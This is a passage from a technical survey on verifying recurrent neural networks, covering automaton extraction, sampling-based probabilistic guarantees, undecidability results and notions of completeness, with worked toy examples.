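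This is good evidence that the program is tight on these networks, because the true constant must lie within the gap. Ten million random pairs of inputs gave much smaller ratios than gradient ascent, so random testing would have made the networks look safer than they are. Hamelbeck and Schiffer do not compare RNN-SDP with other certified bounds. They also don't report the number of hidden units or the solving times, so it is unclear how large a network the method can handle.

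When every step is perturbed, K has the same weakness as the gain. The leaky accumulator has K ≈ 1.15 for long sequences. If each of 100 inputs may change by up to 0.5, the changes have a combined norm of up to 5. The certificate then bounds the change in output by 5.8, while the contraction argument bounds it by 1.

### Solving time and failed tests

The search for P has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns, and Λ adds another n. A general-purpose interior-point solver repeatedly solves a dense linear system with one equation per unknown. Each solve takes time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, so the work per iteration grows roughly as n⁶. Going from 16 to 128 hidden units raises the number of unknowns from 152 to 8,384 and the work by a factor of about 170,000. ReLU constraints across several steps need even more unknowns. With 64 units and blocks of four steps, the multipliers alone account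 for about 131,000 unknowns in the 2024 block test.

The published ReLU examples are tiny by comparison. Those of Vahedi Noori and colleagues have one or two ReLUs. In the 2026 paper, the average solving time rose from 0.46 seconds with no links between steps to 1.34 seconds with links to three past steps. This shows the effect of linking more steps, but not of adding units. Ebihara and colleagues say tighter approximations of copositivity are prohibitive for networks of realistic size. RNN-SDP avoids the n² unknowns of P because it needs only one multiplier for each unit at each step, but its matrix has a row for every input and hidden value in the sequence, or 1,916 rows for 16 units, three inputs and 100 steps.

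If a solver finds P and the multipliers, anyone can check the matrix inequality independently, preferably in exact arithmetic because solvers work with rounded numbers. If the program has no solution, then no P and multipliers of the chosen form satisfy the inequality, but the network may still be stable, as ReLU(−2h) was. The program can fail on a stable network because the constraints also admit other activation functions, or because proving stability requires a Lyapunov function that isn't quadratic. Unlike branch-and-bound, semidefinite programming doesn't supply a candidate input sequence to run through the network when it fails. Linking more steps may produce a proof, but refuting the property requires a run of the network that violates it.

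## Learned automata and sampling: guarantees with a stated probability

The proofs so far all use the network's weights, so each works only for certain cells or up to a certain size. An alternative for networks that read symbols, such as letters or log entries, ignores the weights. It runs the network on many words, builds a small automaton that gives the same answers, and verifies the automaton for words of any length. This works for every kind of cell, but testing is the only evidence that the automaton matches the network, so a positive result holds only with a stated probability.

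### Learning an automaton from questions

A deterministic finite automaton has finitely many states, one of which is its fixed starting state. Each letter moves it to one next state, and it accepts a word if it ends in a state marked as accepting. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) extracted such automata from trained networks with L*, a learning algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L* uses membership queries to check whether the network accepts a particular word, which takes one run of the network. It uses equivalence queries to check whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same words as the network and, if not, to obtain a word on which they differ.

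For example, let the leaky accumulator read the letters a (input 3) and b (input −3), and accept a word if the final state exceeds 4. L* first queries the empty word, a and b. The network rejects all three, so the first automaton has a single state and rejects everything. The word aa is a counterexample, because the network ends in state 4.5 and accepts it. L* then also records whether the network accepts each word followed by another a.

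| Word | On its own | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| empty, b, ab, aab | reject | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| aa, aaa | accept | accept |

Words with the same entries lead to the same automaton state, so the new automaton has three states. It accepts exactly the words that end in aa. The hidden state can take infinitely many values, but the automaton agrees with the network on every word because each letter maps each of the sets {0}, {3} and [4.5, 6) into one of these sets. L* doesn't supply this inductive argument about hidden states, because it uses only the network's outputs.

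Equivalence queries are the hard part because, by Bollig's undecidability theorem, no algorithm can tell for every network whether it is equivalent to the automaton that rejects everything. Weiss and colleagues therefore use an approximate test. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and use the first hidden state that reaches a region to represent all of it, which gives a second rough model of the network alongside the automaton from L*. When the two models classify a word differently, the method runs the network on that word. Either the word is a counterexample for L*, or two hidden states in one region behave differently and the method splits the region. The test ends when the models agree, but Weiss and colleagues point out that both may still differ from the network.

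This search finds words that random sampling misses. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses in an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets. When the counterexamples for L* came from random words, up to 1,000 of each length, the learned automata handled nesting only to depth 2 for one network and depth 3 for the other. With the region-based search, both reached depth 8. Random sampling rarely produces deeply nested words; the probability that a random six-symbol word is "((()))" is about 1 in 482 million.

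Another network, an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. The method took 1.6 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". But it did not find a good automaton for the network. After three minutes L* proposed one with 134 states, whose answers on the training words were close to random. A network that has learned a complicated rule may have no small automaton.

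### Checking the property while learning

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) show in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* that checking a property on a finished extracted automaton can produce false counterexamples. They trained an LSTM on command sequences of a cruise controller and checked a rule about braking. Five of the extracted automata violated the rule, but the network rejected every counterexample, and two million random words for each automaton contained no real violation. To avoid this, they apply L* directly to the set of words that the network accepts and the property forbids. L* creates an accepting state only after the network has accepted such a word, so if the resulting automaton accepts any word, the network violates the property.

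Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead learn the network's own language and check each intermediate automaton. A second automaton describes the words that the property allows. The loop runs as follows:

1. L* proposes an automaton H.
2. A model checker looks for a word that H accepts and the property forbids. This search is exact and covers words of every length, because it only has to explore the finitely many pairs of states of the two automata.
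3. If there is such a word, the network reads it. If the network accepts it, the property is false. If not, H is wrong about this word, and L* uses it to refine H.
4. If there is none, the method runs the network on random words and looks for one that the network accepts and H rejects. Such a word also refines H. If none turns up, the answer is "satisfied".

One property to check is that the leaky accumulator accepts only words ending in three a's. The three-state automaton above yields the counterexample aa, and the network accepts it too, so the property is false.

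To test the loop, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random automata over a five-letter alphabet, trained an LSTM on each, and wrote 138 properties. Each property allows every word that the original automaton accepts, and usually others, so any violation is a mistake by the LSTM. The table compares the loop with random testing and with extracting an automaton first. All columns except the number of mistakes are averages.

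| Method | Seconds | Mistakes found | Length of counterexample | Membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 92 | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed loop | 21 | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

The loop was fast and its counterexamples were short, but random testing found more mistakes. The automata also helped to generalise from single errors. In one case the counterexample was abcee, and abce formed a cycle in the automaton. The network wrongly accepted the word with this cycle repeated 1 to 100 times. An automated version of this check found similar families of errors for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

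In a second experiment, seven networks learned to recognise chains of contacts between people, as in contact tracing. The property was that neighbours in an accepted chain must have met at some time. The loop refuted it for all seven networks in 0.41 seconds on average. Random testing took 0.48 seconds, so the loop's main advantage was again shorter counterexamples, with 2 people each instead of 13. But the training chains had between 5 and 15 people, so an error on a chain of two is weak evidence of how the networks perform on the chains they were meant to judge.

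### What "satisfied" means

If the loop answers "satisfied", then with confidence 1 − δ, a random word has a probability below ε of being one that the network accepts and the property forbids. The required number of random words follows from a short calculation. Suppose the network accepts and H rejects a share of at least ε of all words, weighted by probability. The chance that N independent random words include none of these is at most (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN). The loop may run the random test many times, so round i may fail with probability at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities add up to less than δ. Setting e^(−εN) = δ/2^i gives the sample size that Mayr and colleagues use:

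N = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

For ε = δ = 0.01, the first round needs 530 words and the tenth 1,154. The size of the network does not matter.

The experiment above shows that the loop can declare a false property satisfied. Random testing found mistakes for at least 13 properties where the loop found none. At most four runs of the loop can have timed out, since the average was 21 seconds and the limit was ten minutes, if timeouts count at their full length. The loop therefore declared at least nine false properties satisfied. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which with ε = 0.0005 allows violations rarer than one word in 2,000. Mayr and colleagues had a similar result with a network trained on two kinds of brackets. At each setting, one of five runs found a violation, while at least two others ended without finding it.

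The guarantee depends on the distribution from which words are sampled. Khmelnitsky and colleagues end a word with a fixed probability p at each step, so the average length is 1/p − 1. With p = 0.1, the average is 9 letters, and only one word in about 38,000 has 100 letters or more. A sample of 530 words will almost certainly contain none that long. The network could accept every forbidden word of 100 letters or more, and the guarantee would still hold. Such words may be common in use, and an attacker can choose them.

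Changing the sampler also changes what the guarantee covers. The journal version, *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), compares three ways to choose words for step 4. Words from the fixed distribution led to 94 mistakes, words drawn with the help of H to 109, and a search guided by the network's own scores to 30. The calculation above assumes that words are drawn independently from one distribution. The guided search doesn't draw words this way, and the sampler based on H is modified to avoid repeats, so the stated ε and δ do not strictly apply to either.

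### Hidden states that a policy can reach

The other use of sampling is to verify agents trained by reinforcement learning, which use rewards to learn a policy for choosing actions. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses how often a recurrent policy chooses a bad action, such as moving into an obstacle, in a given situation. The current observation is fixed, but the hidden state depends on how the agent got there. A hidden state is feasible if some history of the trained policy produces it in that situation. The goal is to measure the share of feasible hidden states that lead to a bad action.

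The paper proves that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula. The proof considers a single step with a fixed observation, where the policy is a feed-forward network that takes the hidden state as input. Measuring the part of such a network's input space that violates a property was already known to be #P-hard, so the difficulty remains even if every hidden state is feasible. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that exact measurement is infeasible for any non-trivial policy. The paper's own experiments include exact calculations for small networks.

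Its method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share instead. During training it records which hidden states occur in which situations, and it trains a classifier to recognise feasible ones. It then samples hidden states at random, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to a bad action. The error margin has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate ê, an allowance ε_clf for the uncertainty in that rate, and an allowance ε_ver for the sampling. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives the number of accepted states required:

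N ≥ ln(2/δ_ver)/(2ε_ver²)

Here δ_ver is the permitted probability that the sampling error exceeds ε_ver. The same formula gives the number of validation examples for the classifier. With ê = 0.01, both error allowances at 0.02 and a total confidence of 99.9 per cent, each sample needs 10,368 states. The sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the allowance, so an allowance ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many states. The paper acknowledges that measuring very rare violations therefore requires very large samples.

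The experiments tested GRU policies on two tasks. In the navigation task, one agent sees only the neighbouring cells of a grid and must avoid obstacles. In the other, two agents must push a box together. The table shows average violation rates with a million sampled states and 99 per cent confidence. "Unfiltered" means sampling without the classifier, and "exact" means a volume calculation that uses the same classifier and the linear bounds of Ko and colleagues.

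| Task | GRU units | Unfiltered | Exact (seconds) | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.43% (216) | 1.42% | ±1.00 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.01% (1,051) | 13.37% | ±1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | timeout | 0.79% | ±2.61 |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | – | – | 1.18% | ±1.76 |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | – | – | 1.73% | ±2.12 |

Once the classifier was trained, RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds per task, and its results agreed well with those of the exact method on the tasks the exact method finished. In the unfiltered figures for the smallest grid, nearly a quarter of all hidden states lead to a collision, but most of these never occur, which is why feasibility matters. In the last three rows the margin is larger than the estimate, so the guarantee does not exclude a rate of zero.

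The guarantee also has a gap, because the theorem concerns violating states as a share of all hidden states, whereas the estimator divides by the states that the classifier accepts. On the 8 × 8 grid the classifier accepted 11 per cent of states, so the reported 13.37 per cent is only about 1.5 per cent of the whole space. For a guarantee about the share among feasible states, the classifier's part of the margin, about 0.53 points, would have to be divided by 0.11, raising the total margin from 1.05 points to about 5.3. By the same calculation, the estimate for the 4 × 4 grid would no longer exclude zero.

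When there are several agents, RNN-ProVe analyses each one separately and reports the highest violation rate. But it defines a violation as at least one agent misbehaving, and the probability of that can exceed the highest individual rate. If two agents each have a rate of 1.7 per cent, at least one could misbehave in up to 3.4 per cent of cases.

### The same property under three guarantees

Let the accumulator and the leaky accumulator both read the letters a and b, again as inputs 3 and −3. The property that the state never exceeds 60 is true for the leaky accumulator but false for the accumulator, which reaches 63 after 21 a's.

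| Method | Leaky accumulator | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive invariant | [0, 6] proves the property | none exists |
| Property-directed loop, 530 words | "satisfied" | "satisfied" with probability 0.97 |
| RNN-ProVe, next letter a | estimate 0, plus a margin | estimate 0 if training never went above 57 |

For the loop, suppose the network accepts a word if the final state exceeds 60, and the property forbids it to accept any word. The first automaton rejects everything and so satisfies the property, which means the result depends on the random test. With p = 0.1 and equally likely letters, the probability of reaching a given height is multiplied by 0.627 for every additional 3 units. A random word therefore ends above 60 with probability 0.627^21, or about 0.0055 per cent, and a test of 530 words will probably find no violation. If the average length were 99 letters instead of 9,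 the probability would be 5 per cent and the test would almost certainly find one, but it would still miss the violations if the limit were 600.

RNN-ProVe can miss the violation for a different reason. The letter a breaks the limit from any state above 57. If no training run reached such a state, the classifier has no examples showing that these states are feasible and will probably reject them. Validation examples from the same runs can't reveal the error.

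## What completeness can mean when sequences have no maximum length

Sampling can miss violations that occur only in long sequences, and invariants and contraction certificates can fail to prove that a safe network is safe. For recurrent ReLU networks with exact real arithmetic and no limit on sequence length, no algorithm can always end with a proof or a counterexample, because these networks can carry out any computation.

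### A tape stored in two numbers

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has finitely many control states and an endless tape of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol under its head, writes a new one, changes its control state and moves the head one cell left or right. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts. If recurrent networks can imitate all Turing machines, no algorithm can decide for every network whether it ever reaches a given set of states.

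Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1995 that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. To fit an endless tape into a fixed number of units, they treat the tape as two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the head and one for those to the right, with the symbol nearest the head on top. They encode each stack as the digits of one number between 0 and 1.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, use this idea with the tape symbols 0, 1 and 2. Let l and r be the numbers for the left and right stacks, and s the symbol under the head. If the machine writes s′ and moves right, then

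- l becomes (l + s′)/10
- s becomes the first digit of r
- r becomes 10r minus its first digit

For example, let l = 0.12, s = 2 and r = 0.21. After the machine writes 1 and moves right, l is 0.112, s is 2 and r is 0.1. Moving left swaps the roles of the two stacks.

Everything here is linear except finding the first digit, which means rounding 10r down to a whole number. Hosseini and colleagues object to a published version of this proof because rounding down is discontinuous, and no ReLU network can compute a discontinuous function. They are right about arbitrary numbers, but the proof needs only numbers whose digits are 0, 1 or 2. For these, z = 10r always lies in [0, 0.23], [1, 1.23] or [2, 2.23], and a continuous function can rise in the gaps between these intervals:

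first digit = 2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3z − 1)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3z − 4))

At z = 1.2 this gives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, which is correct. At z = 1.5 it gives the wrong answer, 1.5, but no tape produces z = 1.5, so the objection does not refute the theorem. The machine's instruction table adds no difficulty, because control states and symbols are whole numbers with gaps between them. A plain recurrent layer applies only one ReLU per unit per step, but it can spread each move of the machine over several steps.

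In Akintunde and colleagues' system, the agent has no memory and always takes the same action, while a piecewise linear environment simulates the machine. A memoryless agent can instead do all the computing if the environment stores its last action and returns it as the next observation. Both systems have one starting state and no uncertainty, yet it is undecidable whether their single run eventually reaches the halting state. The feedback loop alone provides enough memory. The 2025 proof by Hosseini and colleagues concerns a recurrent agent whose environment also returns its last action. It uses an earlier theorem about recurrent networks to show that it is undecidable whether the agent's action ever exceeds a constant between 0 and 1.

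Two numbers are enough to simulate a Turing machine even without separate units for the control state. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994 that piecewise affine maps of the plane can do this, so reachability is undecidable for them too. Removing the ReLUs does not make the problem easy. For a linear network h_t = W h_{t−1} with one output, deciding whether the output stays non-negative forever is called the positivity problem. Ouaknine and Worrell solved it in 2014 for up to five dimensions, but the general case is open.

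### Undecidability in a contracting network

The tape encoding multiplies a number by 10 whenever it removes a symbol from a stack, so it also multiplies small differences between states by 10. Contraction shrinks such differences at every step, but Bollig's proof of the undecidability theorem from the first section shows that contraction alone does not make verification decidable.

The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Each letter of an alphabet has two binary words, a first and a second. The problem is to decide whether some non-empty sequence of letters gives the same string when its first words are joined as when its second words are joined. This is undecidable, even if every word begins with 1. If the letter a has the words 10 and 101, and b has 11 and 1, then ab is a solution because both strings are 1011.

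A network can keep track of the two strings with two numbers, p and q, which start at 0. Each new bit u on the first side changes p to (p + u)/2, and each new bit on the second side changes q in the same way. The newest bit is therefore always the first binary digit after the point.

| Letters read | First string | p | Second string | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | empty | 0 | empty | 0 |
| a | 10 | 0.25 | 101 | 0.625 |
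| ab | 1011 | 0.8125 | 1011 | 0.8125 |

Every word begins with 1, so the last binary digit of both p and q is 1, and p and q can be equal only if the strings they encode are equal. The network can therefore reach a state with p = q after at least one letter if and only if the correspondence problem has a solution.

Bollig builds the network by way of probabilistic automata, whose state probabilities become the hidden state. His method of selecting the right update for each letter also works directly. The network has one unit for each letter α and each side, and p is the sum of the units on the first side. If the first word for α has k bits and would turn p = 0 into the number w, then the unit computes

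p_α = ReLU(2^{−k} p + w + x_α − 1)

where p is the old sum and x_α is 1 if the current letter is α and 0 otherwise. The expression 2^{−k} p + w never exceeds 1, so the unit is zero whenever the letter is not α.

No run leaves the region where p and q lie between 0 and 1, and on that region this network is a contraction with ρ = 0.5, measured by the sum of absolute differences. The influence of its starting state fades at least as fast as in the leaky accumulator. It is still undecidable whether the network can reach p = q, because this property depends on exact equality, so even a bit from the distant past can change whether it holds.

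### Why violations are easier to find than proofs

For a ReLU network with linear conditions, a verifier can unroll one step, then two, then three, and so on, deciding each query exactly. If the network violates an output bound at step T, this search finds the violation when it reaches T, but the search never ends if the bound holds at every step.

If an algorithm eventually confirmed every safe network and never confirmed an unsafe one, running it in parallel with the search for violations would decide every case, which is impossible. Every sound method therefore fails to prove some safe network safe. Adding that network as a special case produces another sound method, which must also miss some safe network.

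The theorem also rules out a general rule for when to stop unrolling. If an algorithm could compute from the weights a number of steps within which any violation must appear, checking that many steps would decide the property. So no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the shortest violation.

Other temporal properties behave differently. In a system with a single run, such as the one in the 2020 proof, unrolling can confirm that the run eventually halts but can't show that it never does. No finite number of steps can settle whether an agent keeps returning to its base forever. No search can eventually confirm every true case of this property or refute every false one.

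For LSTMs and GRUs, exact queries are unavailable, so the search for violations is slightly weaker. Running the network on an ever finer grid of input sequences, with ever higher precision, eventually finds any violation that strictly exceeds the threshold and persists under small changes to the input.

Bollig concludes that it is important to look for suitable restrictions or abstractions. Several weaker forms of completeness are possible, and each either restricts the problem or allows a less precise answer.

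### Completeness for each fixed horizon

If the horizon T is fixed in advance, exact unrolling always gives an answer for a ReLU network. Deciding whether a violation exists is then NP-complete, provided that the problem size counts all T copies of the cell. This condition matters because a horizon of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, while the unrolled network contains a million copies of the cell.

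Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, studied how this choice affects the difficulty of deciding whether some input sequence leads a state space model to an accepting state. Like recurrent networks, these models carry a state from step to step, but they update it linearly, with coefficients that may depend on the current input. The problem is undecidable in general and NP-complete if the maximum length is written in unary, as a row of that many marks. If the length is written in binary, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best known upper bound is NEXPTIME, which allows guessing followed by exponentially long checking.

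Branching properties are also harder to verify. Akintunde and colleagues allow the environment several possible next states, and formulas that combine "for some next state" with "for all next states" up to a fixed depth. They prove that verification is PSPACE-hard and lies in coNEXPTIME, the counterpart of NEXPTIME in which the guess is a refutation. A direct encoding of "for all next states" needs a copy of the remaining formula for each next state. With three possible next states and ten such levels, that is 3^10 = 59,049 copies.

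A verification method can be complete for each fixed sequence length T without being complete for all lengths together. Under free inputs in [−3, 3], the leaky accumulator reaches at most 6(1 − 0.5^t) after t steps. The bound h ≤ 5.99 first fails at step 10, h ≤ 5.999 at step 13 and h ≤ 5.999999 at step 23. The bound h ≤ 6 never fails, but for every horizon T, some smaller bound also holds through step T and fails later.

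### Completeness for finite precision

A computer stores each hidden unit in a fixed number of bits, so a real implementation has finitely many states. As in the k-induction of Sheeran and colleagues, a search can skip runs that repeat a state, so with N states a horizon of N − 1 is enough. A network with 16 units of 32 bits each has 2^512 states, which makes that horizon too long to be useful in practice.

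The search needs far less memory than time. It can guess the inputs one at a time and keep only the current state and a step counter, which take 512 bits each. By Savitch's theorem, a systematic search can replace the guessing using at most about the square of this memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE when its size includes all the bits of the state. Alsmann and Lange prove that the corresponding problem for state space models with fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete or lies in EXPSPACE, which allows exponential memory, depending on how the bit width is written. One would expect the higher limit when the width is written in binary, since a few digits can then describe a very long number.

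With finite precision, exhaustive search can be practical for very small networks. A network with eight units of four bits has 2^32 states, or about 4.3 billion, and a table with one bit per state takes half a gigabyte. If the network's inputs come from a small alphabet rather than the real numbers, a program can visit every reachable state. Step activations, which output only 0 or 1, reduce the number of states to 2^n for n units, so a network with 16 units has only 65,536. Bollig sets an exercise to prove that the acceptance question is decidable for networks with a step function in the hidden layer and undecidable for networks with ReLU in both layers.

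Unlike exact MILP encodings, this notion covers LSTMs and GRUs, because a sigmoid in finite precision has finitely many input-output pairs. But the result applies only to the arithmetic that the verifier models, which can give a different answer from the mathematical network even on simple properties. The table compares the two toy networks under a constant input of 3, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic with the standard rounding rule.

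| Network | Real numbers | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky accumulator | approaches 6 but never reaches it | equals 6 from step 25 on |
| Accumulator | grows without limit | stops at 67,108,864 |

Just below 6, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, and at step 25 the sum rounds up to 6. Above 67,108,864 (2^26), they are 8 apart, so adding 3 to the accumulator rounds back to its old value. The accumulator takes about 18 million steps to get there.

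The state of the leaky accumulator thus stays below 6 in exact arithmetic but not in the implementation. The accumulator's state is unbounded in exact arithmetic but bounded on the machine. A proof in finite precision also depends on details such as the order in which the program adds the terms of a sum, so it may not hold when the network runs on different hardware.

### Completeness relative to a template

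The reachable set is an inductive invariant, and every other inductive invariant contains it. A property of the form "no run enters a bad state" is therefore true if and only if some inductive invariant proves it. However, the reachable set may have no description that a verifier can use.

If every safe ReLU network had an invariant made of finitely many polytopes with rational coefficients, two programs run side by side could decide whether any given network is safe. One would list all such sets and check each exactly, while the other unrolled the network in search of a violation, and one of the two would always succeed. But safety is undecidable for these networks, so some safe networks have no such invariant. The same reasoning applies to k-induction with ever larger k, and to any other kind of proof that a computer can list and check.

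A network with two units and no inputs shows how this can happen. Let

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + b), with W = [0.6 −0.8; 0.8 0.6] and b = (12, −4)

and let h_0 = (11, 10). Each step rotates the state by about 53.13 degrees around (10, 10) without changing its distance from that point. The state stays on a circle of radius 1, so the first unit never exceeds 11. The angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the run never repeats and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle.

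Any invariant made of finitely many polygons, edges included, must contain the whole circle because it contains the whole run. If the invariant contains any other point less than 10 away from the centre, where both ReLUs stay active, it must also contain the full circle through that point. Inside the disc of radius 10, any boundary of the invariant would therefore have to consist of circles. Polygons have straight edges, so there can be no boundary there, and the invariant must contain the entire disc, including the point (20, 10). No finite number of polygons can therefore prove a bound below 20 on a unit that never exceeds 11. The disc of radius 1 around (10, 10) is also an invariant, and it gives the exact bound of 11.

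For ReLU cells, whether an invariant exists is decidable once its form is fixed. A box invariant exists if some lower and upper limits pass the start, step and safety checks for all hidden states in the box and all allowed inputs. If the conditions on inputs and outputs are linear, this can be written as a formula of linear real arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison, "there exists" and "for all", but no products of variables. To prove that such formulas are decidable, Bollig builds a finite automaton that reads the digits of real numbers and accepts those that satisfy the formula. Because the formula combines "there exist" with "for all", it falls outside the NP-complete fragment that covers single verification queries. For boxes around one recurrent layer, Jacoby and colleagues avoid this general procedure by using MILP directly.

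If the directions of a polytope's faces are also unknown, the formula multiplies unknown coefficients by hidden states. Tarski proved that real arithmetic with multiplication is still decidable, and later algorithms decide it in doubly exponential time. The search for an invariant is therefore decidable for ellipsoids and for polytopes with a fixed number of faces. In the rotation example, a search for a polytope that proves h_1 ≤ 12 for the first unit would correctly find none, whatever the number of faces, while a search for an ellipsoid would succeed. For sigmoid and tanh cells, the formula involves the exponential function, and whether such formulas are decidable is the open problem mentioned in the first section.

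For a given template, it is always possible to determine whether a suitable invariant exists, but the property may still be true if none does. For the leaky accumulator and the property h ≤ β, an interval [0, u] works if 0.5u + 3 ≤ u and u ≤ β, so a suitable interval exists exactly when β is at least 6. The property is also true exactly when β is at least 6, so in this case the template decides it.

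### Completeness up to a margin

Another option is to accept a slightly imprecise answer. For contracting networks, a procedure can always end with either a proof or a real run that comes within a chosen distance δ of a violation. This guarantee is derived here from the definition of contraction, not from a published theorem.

Let B be a region of hidden states that contains h_0 and that no step leaves, and let D be its diameter, the largest distance between two of its points. Suppose the cell is a contraction on B with factor ρ. Choose k so that

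ρ^k D ≤ δ, or equivalently k ≥ ln(D/δ)/ln(1/ρ)

and then run two checks with an exact verifier:

1. Starting from h_0, can any input sequence reach a bad state within k steps? If so, the property is false.
2. Starting from any state in B, can any input sequence of length k end in a bad state? If not, the property is true for every horizon.

The second conclusion holds because every state after step k lies k steps after some state in B, and the first check covers the earlier steps. If the second check finds a bad final state, it may have started from a state that no run reaches, but feeding the same k inputs to the network from h_0 gives a real run. The two starting states are at most D apart, so the two final states are at most ρ^k D ≤ δ apart, and the real run ends within δ of a bad state.

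The leaky accumulator can produce all three outcomes. Its region B is [0, 6], so D is 6, and ten steps are enough for δ = 0.01.

| Property | Check from h_0 = 0 | Check from all of [0, 6] | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 5.99 | reaches 5.9941 | not needed | false |
| h ≤ 5.995 | passes | fails, as 6 stays at 6 | a real run reaches 5.9941 |
| h ≤ 6 | passes | passes | true |

The second property is false, since the state reaches 5.9971 at step 11. The procedure doesn't find this violation, but it reports a run that comes within 0.001 of the limit. If a property holds by a margin of more than δ, the procedure always proves it, because a near miss can't occur.

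A simpler version uses only the truncated network from the section on contraction. It requires all runs from h_0 to stay more than δ away from bad states for k steps, but needs no second check. It can't prove h ≤ 6 in the example, because 5.9941 is within 0.01 of 6. The second check is the maximal-invariant search started from B, and k-induction can strengthen it by assuming that the earlier states are good.

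The required number of steps depends only logarithmically on δ but strongly on ρ. The table shows k for D = 10, and the number of ReLUs in one unrolling of a 16-unit network for δ = 0.01.

| ρ | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | ReLUs for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 | 88 | 1,056 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 688 | 917 | 11,008 |

In the 2025 experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, the best exact method took several minutes for ten steps, so only the first row is clearly feasible. For the stable LSTMs of Miller and Hardt, whose inequalities guarantee a ρ of about 0.997, k would be about 2,300. Linear relaxations can handle longer unrollings than an exact solver, but a verifier that uses them may again return "unknown".

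The distances also depend on the norm in which the network contracts. If converting to Euclidean distance introduces a factor of 10, as in the earlier example with a weighted norm and ρ = 0.61, reaching the same Euclidean margin takes about five extra steps. Multiplying δ by the dual norm of the output weights gives the margin on an output.

This guarantee requires both contraction and a margin. The network for Post's correspondence problem contracts with ρ = 0.5, but its property, p ≠ q, leaves no margin. If the question were only whether p and q can come close to each other, checking short sequences would be enough, because bits that have moved beyond the seventh binary place change each number by less than 0.008. The simulated Turing machine has a wide margin, since its halting state is a whole unit away from every other control state. However, it does not contract, because removing a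 symbol from a stack magnifies differences tenfold, and the halting problem remains undecidable.

A margin also helps with cells that have no exact encoding. For a fixed k and bounded inputs, an LSTM or GRU is a continuous function of its starting state and inputs. If a verifier keeps splitting the ranges of both, its bounds on the state after k steps eventually come within another δ of the true values. It then stops with either a proof or a real run at most 2δ from a violation. The search is guaranteed to end, but it can take a long time because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and hidden units.

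The following table lists what each notion requires and costs.

| Notion of completeness | Assumption | Cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each fixed horizon T | ReLU cell, linear conditions | NP-complete in the size of the unrolled network | unrolling with an exact solver |
| For finite precision | exact model of the machine's arithmetic | polynomial memory, but up to 2^(nb) states for n units of b bits | search through all reachable states |
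| Relative to a template | ReLU cell, fixed form of invariant | up to doubly exponential time if face directions are unknown | MILP for boxes, real arithmetic in general |
| Up to a margin δ | contraction by ρ on a region of diameter D | two unrollings of ln(D/δ)/ln(1/ρ) steps, rounded up | contraction certificate, then exact unrolling |
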